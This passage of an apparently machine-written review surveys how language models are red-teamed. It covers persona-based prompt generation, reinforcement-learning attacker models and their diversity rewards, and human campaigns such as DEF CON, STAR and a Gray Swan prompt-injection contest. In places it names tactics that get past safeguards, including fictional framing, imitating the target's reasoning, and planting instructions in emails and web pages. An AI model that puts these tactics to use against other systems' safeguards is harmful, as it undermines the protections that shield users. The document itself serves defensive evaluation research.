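| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Generated users | 15% | 0.67 |

Ordinary-user personas produced more varied prompts than expert personas, whether the personas were fixed or generated, but expert personas had higher success rates. All four fixed personas produced less varied prompts than using no persona, presumably because prompts written in a single persona tend to reuse the same words. Testers who want variety should therefore change the persona often.

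The diversity score counts shared single words, so a change of subject raises it as easily as a change of style. Another measure in the paper subtracts the embedding of the original request from that of each successful rewrite, which partly removes topic, and then calculates how much these differences vary. Users also score higher than experts on this measure, at 1.71 to 1.85 compared with 1.66 to 1.72.

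The size of the advantage is uncertain. The follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), again gives generated users a diversity score of 0.67, the highest of any condition. But it reports 0.63 for the second fixed user, which is above its baseline, while the 2025 paper reported 0.54. That difference of 0.09 is larger than the 0.05 gap between generated users and generated experts.

### One voice in every cell

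A model that writes prompts for a hundred cells may use much the same voice in all of them. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) gave an early sign of this. It used Google's PaLM model to list harmful subjects, text formats and world regions, then to write prompts that combined them. It did not involve a model under test, so it could not search for prompts that worked or select them.

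The researchers read 120 of the 3,269 prompts. The intended subject was present in 99.2% and the intended region in 96.7%, but only 85.0% had a plausible text format. PaLM often ignored the format and began with the same stock phrase. How-to guides appeared in 5% of the prompts, while 13 other formats appeared in only one prompt each. PaLM evidently followed instructions about topic better than those about form. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for diverse topics, and leave vocabulary and syntax to later work.

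Later grids have style as an axis but can still hold other features constant. Wang and colleagues ask their attackers for a one-line question without special characters in every cell, even the cells for straightforward requests. If the attackers comply, the prompts that reach 98% coverage include no commands, line breaks or long messages. This gap is large, because models can refuse plain commands and questions at very different rates, and the coverage score doesn't reflect it. Deng and colleagues also restrict each prompt to one line.

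Personas don't necessarily solve the problem. Among the successful prompts written with generated user personas, "compelling narrative" was one of the most distinctive phrases. *PersonaTeaming* suggests that this storytelling may reflect how everyday users write, but it could just as well reflect how GPT-4o writes. Deng and colleagues say their personas are sometimes stereotypical and aren't meant to reproduce what real people with those backgrounds would write.

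An easy check is to have a second language model, or a few people, write some prompts for each cell. If the differences between styles change with the writer, the original results depend on which model wrote the prompts as well as on their style.

### What wider coverage buys in training

Developers also use generated prompts as training data, paired with safe answers. Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The ASR fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, the ASR reached 39%.

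The same 100 cells therefore produced two very different results for the new model. The held-out prompts exploited weaknesses of the old model that training had removed, while the new search could look for others. The fall from 92% to 39% is still a large improvement, but a developer who reported only the 0.3% would greatly overstate it.

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether more varied training data makes a model safer. They generated personas for 14 harm categories, had a language model write requests in each persona's voice, and applied one of six kinds of tactic, including ciphers, translation and the past tense. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from this dataset, and separately on 3,000 from each of six others.

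Training on TRIDENT gave a lower ASR than training on WildBreak, the strongest of the six overall, on past-tense prompts from XSTest (3% against 8%) and on AdvBench prompts rewritten for a persona (9% against 14%). Both tests use tactics that are in TRIDENT's training data. TRIDENT also did better on HarmBench (2% against 9%), but slightly worse on StrongREJECT (9% against 7%) and on a Chinese test (8% against 6%).

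To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Wu and colleagues had a model rewrite the training requests in simpler words. On AdvBench, the attack success rate was 31% without safety training, 27% after training on the simplified requests and 14% after training on the originals. Varied wording seems to account for much of the reduction, unless the simpler versions also lost some of their content.

They also compared mixed tactics with a single tactic. A model trained only on past-tense requests had an ASR of 12% on the past-tense test and 49% on the persona test, where the untrained model had 44%. A model trained on the mixture had ASRs of 3% and 9% on the same tests. But the mixture used only rewrites that had got past Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper mentions no such filter for the past-tense set, so some of the benefit may come from more effective examples rather than more varied ones. Klerings and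 colleagues' training experiment on grammatical form avoids this problem.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) studied how many examples each kind of prompt needs when training activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. Probes that detect high-stakes situations or harmful replies needed a median of 22 generated examples to reach half of their eventual improvement. Probes that detect whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed 164.

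Within any one kind of conversation, instruction-following was not much harder to detect than the other two targets. On all three tasks, a probe needed only 7 to 11 examples of a kind to get halfway on that kind. The tasks differed more in how much training on one kind helped with the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation recognized the rest almost perfectly, but much less carried over for instruction-following. Checkervarty estimates that this weaker transfer accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction-following and the other two tasks on generated data, and 66% on real data.

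The paper offers a rough rule for planning a dataset. With K kinds of example, and T as the average accuracy score of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect), the mixed dataset needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. For the high-stakes task, with four kinds and T at 0.98, that is 1.1 times as many. For instruction-following, with six kinds and T at 0.80, it is three times as many, though the measured figure was about five.

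These kinds were types of conversation, such as medical transcripts, not tones. A developer could run the same check on style by training on fearful requests and testing on angry or polite ones. The results may differ between styles, as they did between grammatical forms when Klerings and colleagues trained a model only on commands.

Generating more examples also can't make up for a generator that writes a certain kind of conversation badly. With real conversations of the right kind, Checkervarty's probes scored 0.99 to 1.00. With generated ones, their scores levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more were added.

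## Training an attacker model and keeping it varied

Wang and colleagues' trained attackers stayed varied because the reward depended on matching an assigned style and harm category. Most trained attackers have no assigned style or category. They earn a reward when the target model gives a harmful answer, and they tend to end up repeating much the same message.

### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

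Suppose an attacker model can word a request in two ways, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. Using each half the time gives a success rate of 55%, which is lower than using only the first. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the attacker toward the first wording, although a developer would want to know about both. If the two worked equally well, the reward would not favour either, but the attacker could still drop one without lowering its reward.

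The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the language model that the attacker started as. The attacker then maximizes

R − β × KL

where R is the average reward, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model was equally likely to use two wordings with success rates s₁ and s₂, the best attacker under this formula uses the first

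exp((s₁ − s₂) / β)

times as often as the second. For success rates of 60% and 50%, that is 2.7 times as often when β is 0.1, but about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.01. A weak penalty therefore does little to prevent narrowing, while a strong one keeps the attacker close to a model that may be bad at attacking.

### Four ways to write test questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstration in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to write questions for a chatbot based on the same model, and used a classifier to count the offensive replies. They compared four methods of writing the questions. The zero-shot method asked Gopher for a list of questions, and the few-shot method added examples, favouring questions that had already drawn offensive replies. The supervised method trained Gopher on successful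 questions, and the last method used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at three strengths.

| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Unique three-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
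| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

All four of the paper's diversity measures rank the methods in this order, from most to least varied. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The other 22% of questions could account for at most 22 percentage points of the attack success rate (ASR). A developer who fixed the chatbot's replies to the invisibility questions could therefore cut the ASR from 42% to 22% or less without fixing any other weakness.

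Higher success did not always make the wording more repetitive. With a smaller Gopher model as the attacker, the few-shot method raised the share of offensive replies from 4.3% to as much as 13.4%, while Self-BLEU rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, a large change in tone or topic that none of the four diversity measures detected.

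### Paying for novelty

One way to keep an attacker model's prompts varied is to reward it for prompts unlike those it has already tried. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) added one reward for sharing few phrases with earlier prompts, another for having a dissimilar embedding, and a bonus for randomness. The resulting prompts were more varied than those of an attacker trained on success alone, and they drew at least as many toxic replies. Changing the KL penalty or sampling more randomly did not achieve both the variety and the success rate.

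The method also found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama 2-7B-Chat, but the four examples in the paper's main text are unconvincing. In one, the model denies that college football is a real sport, which is wrong but hardly toxic. An attacker rewarded for novelty and a high classifier score can succeed by finding new classifier errors, so people need to read a sample of the replies.

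*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes both parts of the reward. The attacker aims for a chosen level of harmfulness instead of the maximum, which leaves it freer to pursue variety. Each new prompt is also compared with the 16 most similar earlier prompts instead of all of them. When novelty is averaged over a long history, repeating an unusual prompt barely lowers its score, so the attacker can keep earning the novelty reward with copies. Comparing a prompt with only its nearest neighbours lowers the reward from the first copy.

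The DiveR-CT paper compared attackers with similar success rates, which matters because variety is easy to achieve with prompts that fail. At success rates of 87% to 89%, the mean embedding distance was 0.03 for the attacker trained on success alone, 0.36 for the curiosity-driven one and 0.38 for DiveR-CT. Their rescaled Vendi scores, which are more sensitive to near-duplicates, were 0.010, 0.076 and 0.110 respectively. DiveR-CT scored 5% higher than the curiosity-driven attacker on embedding distance and 45% higher on the Vendi score.

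*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes the most recent of these methods, which trains the attacker model first for variety and then for toxicity. It reached a Self-BLEU of 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the best competing method, and drew slightly more toxic replies. But the comparison measures variety only in wording, not in tone.

### Separating the goal from the style

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reward variety of style directly. They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo and divided the work into two stages.

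First, a language model produced a varied list of goals, either from scratch or from an existing dataset of human attacks. Each goal had its own success criterion, such as whether the answer explains a particular crime in detail. The goals had to differ from one another but did not have to be effective attacks, and language models are good at producing such lists.

In the second stage, the attacker made a series of attempts at each goal. It saw its earlier attempts and whether they had worked, and it earned more for a new attempt that differed from the most similar earlier one. With ordinary embeddings, much of that difference could come from the goal, so the researchers removed the goal's contribution. They took the embeddings of all the example attacks in a training batch, one per goal, and found the directions they span. If P is the projection onto those directions and φ is the embedding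 of an attack, what remains is

φ_style = φ − φP

and the diversity reward is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the new attempt's φ_style and that of any earlier attempt.

To see the effect, suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first depending only on the goal and the second only on the tone. A frightened question about rice might be (0.9, 0.44) and an angry one (0.9, −0.44). Their cosine similarity is about 0.61, because both are about rice. Removing the first number leaves 0.44 and −0.44, which point in opposite directions, so the similarity falls to −1.

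In real embeddings, what remains is everything that the batch's goals do not account for, including format, length and tactic as well as tone. The attacker could raise its score by adding irrelevant text, so Beutel and colleagues included a length penalty. They then multiplied the rewards:

R = success × similarity to the example × diversity × length

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and the diversity term only to later ones. Multiplying the scores prevents the attacker from neglecting one aim and making up for it with another. For example, an attack that scores 1.0 for success and 0.2 for diversity has a higher average than one that scores 0.5 for both (0.6 against 0.5), but a lower product (0.20 against 0.25).

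The table shows results for attacks meant to get unsafe answers, averaged over ten attempts per goal. Results for the trained methods are also averaged over three training runs. Both diversity columns use cosine distance, and the second removes the goal's contribution.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
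| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goal criteria and similarity to the example | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus a reward for differing from past attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with that reward based on style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Every version of the method produced far more varied attacks than the attacker trained on success alone. Basing the diversity reward on style raised style diversity from 0.38 to 0.48, but the 0.38 figure varied by about 0.14 between runs, so three runs are weak evidence that this last change helped. Training also rewarded the attacker on the same measure that the table reports. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of diversity. When they read the curiosity-driven attacks, they found them fairly uniform despite their diversity scores.

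A bigger problem is that the attacks mostly did not follow their assigned goals. The ASR column counts any answer that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, but by the criteria for the individual goals, the two attackers in the last rows succeeded only 3% of the time. The success reward averaged the filter's score and the goal's criterion, so an attack could get half of it by triggering the filter alone. Multiplying the other terms was meant to prevent this kind of compensation. Attacks that are not about their assigned goals also weaken the style measure, because subtracting the batch's goals may leave some of their real topic in the "style" part.

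The paper's other experiment avoids this problem. It used prompt injections and judged success only by the goal's criterion. Basing the diversity reward on style raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 and lowered the ASR from 42% to 35%. Ordinary diversity, measured by embedding distance, stayed at 0.20, so that measure alone would not have shown the difference in style between the two attackers.

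### How much of an embedding is the request

*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the request dominates a prompt's embedding by comparing pairs of prompts based on 50 AdvBench requests. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, prompts with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. With another embedding model and another list, changing the request still had more than twice the effect of changing the strategy.

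Comparing prompts within a request controls for topic, but the shared request still takes up much of each embedding and can hide differences in how the prompts are written. Removing the directions that identify the request from the embeddings can therefore change which attacker looks most varied. Song and colleagues compared ten attackers on AdvBench. One of them, TROJail, ranked sixth by the distance between prompts for the same request before they removed these directions and first afterward.

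Their own attacker, trained against Llama 3.1 8B, gets one reward for using strategies that are rare among its current attempts and another for writing prompts that differ from other prompts once the request is removed. Only attacks above a minimum level of success receive either reward. In a test with 30 requests, lowering that minimum to zero raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32 but reduced the attack success rate on a single try from 66.7% to 41.3%.

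Song and colleagues then labelled successful attacks on three models, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a separate list of 397 fine-grained strategies. For the same number of successes, their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, an attacker trained without a diversity reward. However, each attack is a conversation of several messages, and each message can have several labels. The training reward let the attacker add a rare strategy to one message while keeping the strategy that worked, so some of the gain may come from having more labels per conversation, the same problem that reversed the ranking of AutoPI and PIMiner.

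The most effective strategies also differed between the three targets, so an attacker specialized in one target's weakness may make another model look safer than it is.

### Randomness without new strategies

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether more randomness in word choice would be enough to prevent narrowing. They trained three attackers identically for 200 steps, except that one earned a bonus for randomness and another used a method that stabilizes it. Then they collected eight prompts per request.

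| Training | ASR | Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Bonus for randomness | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Stabilized randomness | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both diversity scores but lowered ASR by about ten points. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the prompts and found that the other two attackers almost always used crime or thriller fiction. The attacker trained with the bonus produced a wider range of scenarios, but each still wrapped the request in something fictional or professional, so they judged the added variety superficial. A tester studying context could reasonably count some of it as real variety, since a documentary and a training course are different contexts. The new scenarios don't amount to a new strategy, though, and the researchers conclude that the attacker will look for new strategies only if the reward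 refers to strategies.

Narrow attacks may also make poor training material for defenders. The researchers trained a defending model, Qwen2.5-7B, alongside their larger attacker. The ASR against the defender fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of older jailbreaks written in a very different style. They suggest that the attacker's narrowness may explain the difference, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

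### Attack Diversity Retention

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce the narrowing and measure it during training. The measure, Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), compares the distance between prompts for the same request after and before training. With d_b as the mean cosine distance between the prompts for request b, it is

ADR = Σ d_b(after) / Σ d_b(before)

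A value of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of it. For example, two harmless requests with three prompts each give three pairs per request.

| Request | Distances before training | Mean | Distances after training | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long rice keeps | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.15 |
| When the museum opens | 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 | 0.11 |

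The means add up to 0.40 before training and 0.26 after, so ADR is 0.26 / 0.40 = 0.65. Averaging the two requests' ratios, 0.5 and 1.1, would give 0.80. ADR is lower because the request that started with more variety has more weight. ADR also doesn't show that one request gained a little variety.

Tava trained Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender in three separate runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. Each run updated the attacker 24 times and the defender 12 times. After every update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 AdvBench requests, 25 of which had enough valid prompts for comparison. Tava measured the attacker's success against the original defender so that changes in the defender would not affect the measurement.

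| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after the first or second update | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| Final ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Final ADR, adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| ASR on the first try, before and after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Final prompt length, relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Largest strategy's final share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

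All three attackers lost more than a third of their original spread while becoming far more successful. In two runs, however, diversity rose sharply at first, and in run 1 it stayed above its starting level for eight updates. An evaluator who checked only after the second update could have concluded that training made the attacker more varied. Single checks were also noisy later, as in run 1, where ADR rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again.

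Longer prompts explain part of the fall in diversity. Even before training, longer prompts were closer together in the embedding space, and the prompts grew longer in every run. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the estimated loss fell from about 38% to about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals for these adjusted values were all below 1, so a loss of diversity remains likely. But the intervals extended above 0.75, the threshold Tava set for calling an attacker less diverse.

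Attackers can also narrow in different ways that ADR alone does not distinguish. By the end of run 1, 79% of successful attacks used a hypothetical or fictional framing. In run 3, no strategy accounted for more than 32%, yet the two runs had the same ADR to two decimal places. These shares are rough because the strategy labels came from the same embedding model as the distances, and no human checked them.

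Tava stopped training after considering the budget and seeing that the confidence intervals had fallen below 0.75 in all three runs. Because the decision to stop depended on the data, the final result looks somewhat more certain than it is. The planned test on held-out requests was not run. The experiment used only one attacker model and one training method, so it cannot show whether the reward, the changing defender or something else caused the narrowing. ADR uses a general embedding rather than a measure of style, so it might remain high even if an attacker varied its scenarios widely but kept a single tone.

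### What to report about a trained attacker

If a trained attacker supplied the prompts for a suite, an evaluator should describe the attacker as well as the prompts. The most important detail to include is the reward, along with any measure of novelty in it. A diversity score that was part of the reward shows that training worked as intended, but the evaluator needs a different measure to judge how varied the prompts are. Perez and colleagues had no novelty reward, but even in their case readers can learn more about the most successful attacker from a simple word count than from its ASR.

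The evaluator should also report the diversity, ASR and prompt length of the untrained attacker and of the attacker at several stages of training, using the same requests and the same number of prompts each time. The evaluator should report each training run separately, because runs can settle on different strategies. It makes sense to include successful prompts from all stages of training in the suite, since early versions of an attacker may be more varied than the final one.

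To measure style, people should label a sample of the prompts, including failed ones, and report the share of the most common style and the number of styles at a fixed sample size. They should also check how often the attacks pursued their assigned requests. If attacks achieve the assigned goal only 3% of the time, a list of 654 test goals can make coverage look broader than it is, because the list is a better guide to what the attacker was asked to do than to what the suite tested.

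## What human red-teaming campaigns add

Hiring many people to write attacks can add variety that a repetitive attacker model lacks, because each person brings their own vocabulary and experience. But people also reuse attacks that work, especially when they earn more by doing so. The variety a campaign adds depends on who takes part, what the organisers ask for and what they reward.

### Four campaigns

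*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make its chatbots behave badly. Anthropic gave the workers a short list of example topics and otherwise asked them mainly to be creative, keep each conversation to one topic and avoid obvious profanity.

In August 2023, visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON tested eight models. One organiser, Austin Carson, told KQED that the public was invited partly because people from different backgrounds differ in "linguistic style". The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, count 2,244 users, including 220 students flown in from 18 states. The event lasted two and a half days and covered 21 topics, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. KQED reported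 that participants picked challenges from a game board, with 20 points for a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for bias against a group.

Google DeepMind took a more controlled approach with *STAR* (SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming). Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) paid 225 people by the hour and gave them detailed instructions for every conversation.

The most recent of the four is a three-week prompt-injection contest that the company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that contestants competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in emails, web pages and code. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026.

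| Campaign | People | Conversations or attempts | Average per person | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 | 120 | Mostly a fee per five conversations |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 | 8 | Points |
| STAR, 2024 | 225 | 8,360 | 37 | Hourly pay |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | Prizes |

### A few people write most of the prompts

These averages hide large differences between participants. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of their 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. In the Gray Swan contest, the 50 most active of 464 contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

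An effective number of participants makes the two campaigns easier to compare. With s_i as person i's share of the attempts, it is

1 / Σ s_i²

which equals the headcount if everyone contributes equally. Even if the 50 most active people in each campaign contributed equally, and so did everyone else, the effective number would be only about 77 for Anthropic and 64 for Gray Swan. The true figures are probably lower, because activity usually varies within the top 50 too. A long list of occasional participants therefore adds little variety unless the organisers limit how many prompts they take from each person.

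Ganguli and colleagues checked whether prolific workers had distorted their main results, which compared the safety of different models, and found no significant effect. This supports the comparison but doesn't show that the prompts were varied. Some workers reused one sentence pattern and changed only a word or two, which made sense because they were paid per set of five conversations.

The dataset's size didn't guarantee coverage either. None of the nearly 39,000 attacks targeted the models' ability to write code. Anthropic's staff also found a kind of role play that worked but was missing from the workers' attacks.

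Contestants may earn the most by finding one text that works everywhere. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one person, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four groups also each came from a single person. But the five groups contain only 117 attacks, so they don't show that most contestants were copying a template.

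The contest also provides a count of emotional appeals, which is rare. Contestants claimed a valid justification for the harmful action in about 51% of attempts, but tried emotional manipulation in only 0.4% and used another language to evade filters in only 0.6%. Emotional appeals had the lowest success rate of the 27 strategies, at 1.6%, compared with 4.3% for the highest. Contestants saw the agents' responses immediately, so they had reason to drop a tone that didn't seem to work. A tester who wants to know how a model responds to fear or flattery would find few examples among the 271,588 attempts.

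Prizes can affect style more directly. In another contest, described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, which favours concise attacks over long letters or stories. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports that the organisers of the 2024 DEF CON event instead asked for flaws that the model's documentation did not mention, which rewards new findings over repeated successes. How strongly prizes narrow style is uncertain, because these events differed in many other ways.

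A longer contest doesn't necessarily produce more kinds of attack. In the Gray Swan contest, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. But an old tactic can keep succeeding for weeks, so organisers would need to count the new tactics that appear over time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that introduced new target behaviours every week, which gave participants some reason to change tactics.

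### Steering people with parameters

In STAR, a program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling a template with random values. It could set up to five parameters:

- the safety rule to break
- how adversarial to be: low, medium or high
- the use case to imitate, such as looking up information
- a topic, which the participant chose before starting
- a demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes

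This random assignment helps to fill sparsely covered areas, because people can't keep returning to their favourite rule. It also lets researchers estimate the effect of each parameter separately. The drawback is the number of combinations. STAR has 15 demographic groups (four race labels, three gender labels and eight pairings of the two). Crossing them with three levels of adversariality gives 45 cells, before counting use case or topic.

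Weidinger and colleagues got a fairly even spread of attacks across demographic groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. They wanted members of each group to judge the attacks on it, but could not recruit enough participants from these three.

Annotators' judgements differed depending on whether they belonged to the targeted group. According to the paper's tables, annotators from that group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, and other annotators said so in 39%. The attackers' success rates didn't clearly differ by background. Attackers from the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule 26% of the time, and other attackers did so 29% of the time. That comparison doesn't show whether the two groups of attackers wrote differently, because very different styles can succeed equally often.

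None of the five parameters sets grammar, dialect or emotional tone. The use case varies the context, and the level of adversariality affects tone only indirectly. A designer could easily add "frightened" or "formal" to the template, but Weidinger and colleagues warn that people can keep only a limited number of instructions in mind. Replacing a parameter might be better than adding a sixth.

### What a map of conversations shows

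To compare campaigns, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's campaign, DEF CON and a set of real conversations that users had flagged for undesired behaviour. They converted each conversation into an embedding, then reduced it to a point on a two-dimensional map using UMAP, a method designed to keep similar items close together. They divided the points into 20 clusters and labelled them by reading conversations.

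The next table lists each source's three largest clusters, their combined share, and the source's normalized entropy (1 means an even spread). The shares and entropies are calculated from the published counts.

| Source | Largest clusters | Share in those three | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medical topics | 56% | 0.76 |
| Anthropic | Requests for malicious help; creative and sexual writing; crime | 52% | 0.79 |
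| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal data; passwords | 43% | 0.85 |
| Flagged by users | Advice; software and images; refusals and AI training | 55% | 0.81 |

The paper's text says STAR shows low clustering, but the map's caption says its coverage and clustering are similar to those of the other campaigns. The counts fit the caption better. STAR is slightly less even than the other three, but this is hardly a failure, because the researchers deliberately concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes. The map is good evidence that they could steer people toward chosen subjects.

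The map is weaker evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. The DEF CON conversations were the most evenly spread, and that event had its own structure, with 21 topics and a points board. The campaigns also used different people and models, so the map can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

All three campaigns missed much of what users had flagged. Three clusters, one on advice, one on software and images, and one on failures to respond, contained 49% of the flagged conversations but 0.6% of Anthropic's, 0.7% of DEF CON's and 1.3% of STAR's. This is partly because STAR's interface did not let participants upload documents. Users may also flag an answer that is merely useless, so some of the gap may have little to do with safety.

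The map is much less informative about style. The cluster labels mostly describe subjects, which tend to dominate general-purpose embeddings. Each embedding also includes the model's replies, so two identical prompts could appear far apart if one model refused and another answered. Weidinger and colleagues caution that differences in style between the models' replies, or between real users and red-teamers, may have influenced positions on the map.

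Reducing an embedding to two numbers also loses information. Conversations that differ in tone may end up side by side, and the clusters contain the same error because the researchers calculated them from the two-dimensional map. A large area on the map doesn't necessarily mean broad coverage, because UMAP assumes that the data are spread uniformly over an underlying surface, which is unlikely when red-teamers concentrate on tactics that work. A style missing from all four sources leaves no visible gap, since the map has no place reserved for it.

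### Languages and backgrounds

Most of the people who wrote the older English datasets had similar backgrounds. Of the 115 workers on the Anthropic dataset who answered a demographic survey, 94 identified as white and one as Hispanic. STAR recruited more broadly. About 24% of its participants identified as Black and 13% as Hispanic or Latino, but all lived in the United States and attacked the model in English.

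Public institutions have since tried to widen participation. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise with the US standards agency NIST that was open to any adult resident and enrolled 457 people. The organisers then chose the team for a follow-up event from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues say the team still had varied backgrounds, but selecting by score favours people who already know which tactics work.

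They also helped to organise a challenge in Singapore with participants from nine countries. They count nine languages, while *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) counts ten and reports more successful exploits in regional languages than in English. The higher number could partly reflect more attempts, so judging how much weaker the safeguards were would require success rates for each language.

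Translation is another way to cover more languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes joint tests that government institutes and their partners ran in nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, using shared translation guidelines. Translating the same prompts makes results easier to compare, but it carries over the original writers' assumptions about how people ask for things. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues gave a harmless example of a language difference in model responses. Answering a question with "that's a good question" is normal in English but sounds odd in Korean. Prompts written by local speakers are more likely to reflect such differences.

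Asking people to attack a model with stereotypes about their own group may harm them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that their experience is essential for finding subtle bias, but notes that researchers know little about the psychological effects on participants. If the work drives these participants away, the range of voices will shrink again.

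### People against GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker model that it trained against many defending models at once. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared the model with people on scenarios from the Gray Swan contest. They removed the human-written attacks, had models write new ones, and tested the new attacks on GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human success rate when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could query the target and revise its attack, and GPT-Red did best. This is strong evidence that a trained model can outperform people at finding a working attack for a given scenario. The comparison measured only success, so it is not evidence that the model covers a wider range of styles.

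Wallace and colleagues assessed diversity mainly by reading the attacks, which they judged to be highly varied. They also found that attacks an early version of the attacker wrote for one model often failed on others, which suggests that it adapted to each target. Attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of tactics. These findings don't include a count that can be compared with the human contestants' 27 strategies.

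People had also chosen the scenarios, the harmful goals and the places where an attacker could insert text. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Human attacks and GPT-Red's also overlap. One of GPT-Red's most effective tactics is to imitate the target's reasoning, and human contestants had used fake reasoning in 13,878 attempts.

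GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted all the human attacks in the contest dataset. But people wrote those attacks for older models, so the result doesn't show that the same people would fail if they could attack GPT-5.6 directly.

### How teams decide what to include

Interviews with people who build test sets suggest that much of the narrowing happens before anyone writes a prompt. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 researchers, some of whom reused a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made their results comparable. Others relied on personal judgement. One prioritised illegal activities over fake news about celebrities, and another kept only the social stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

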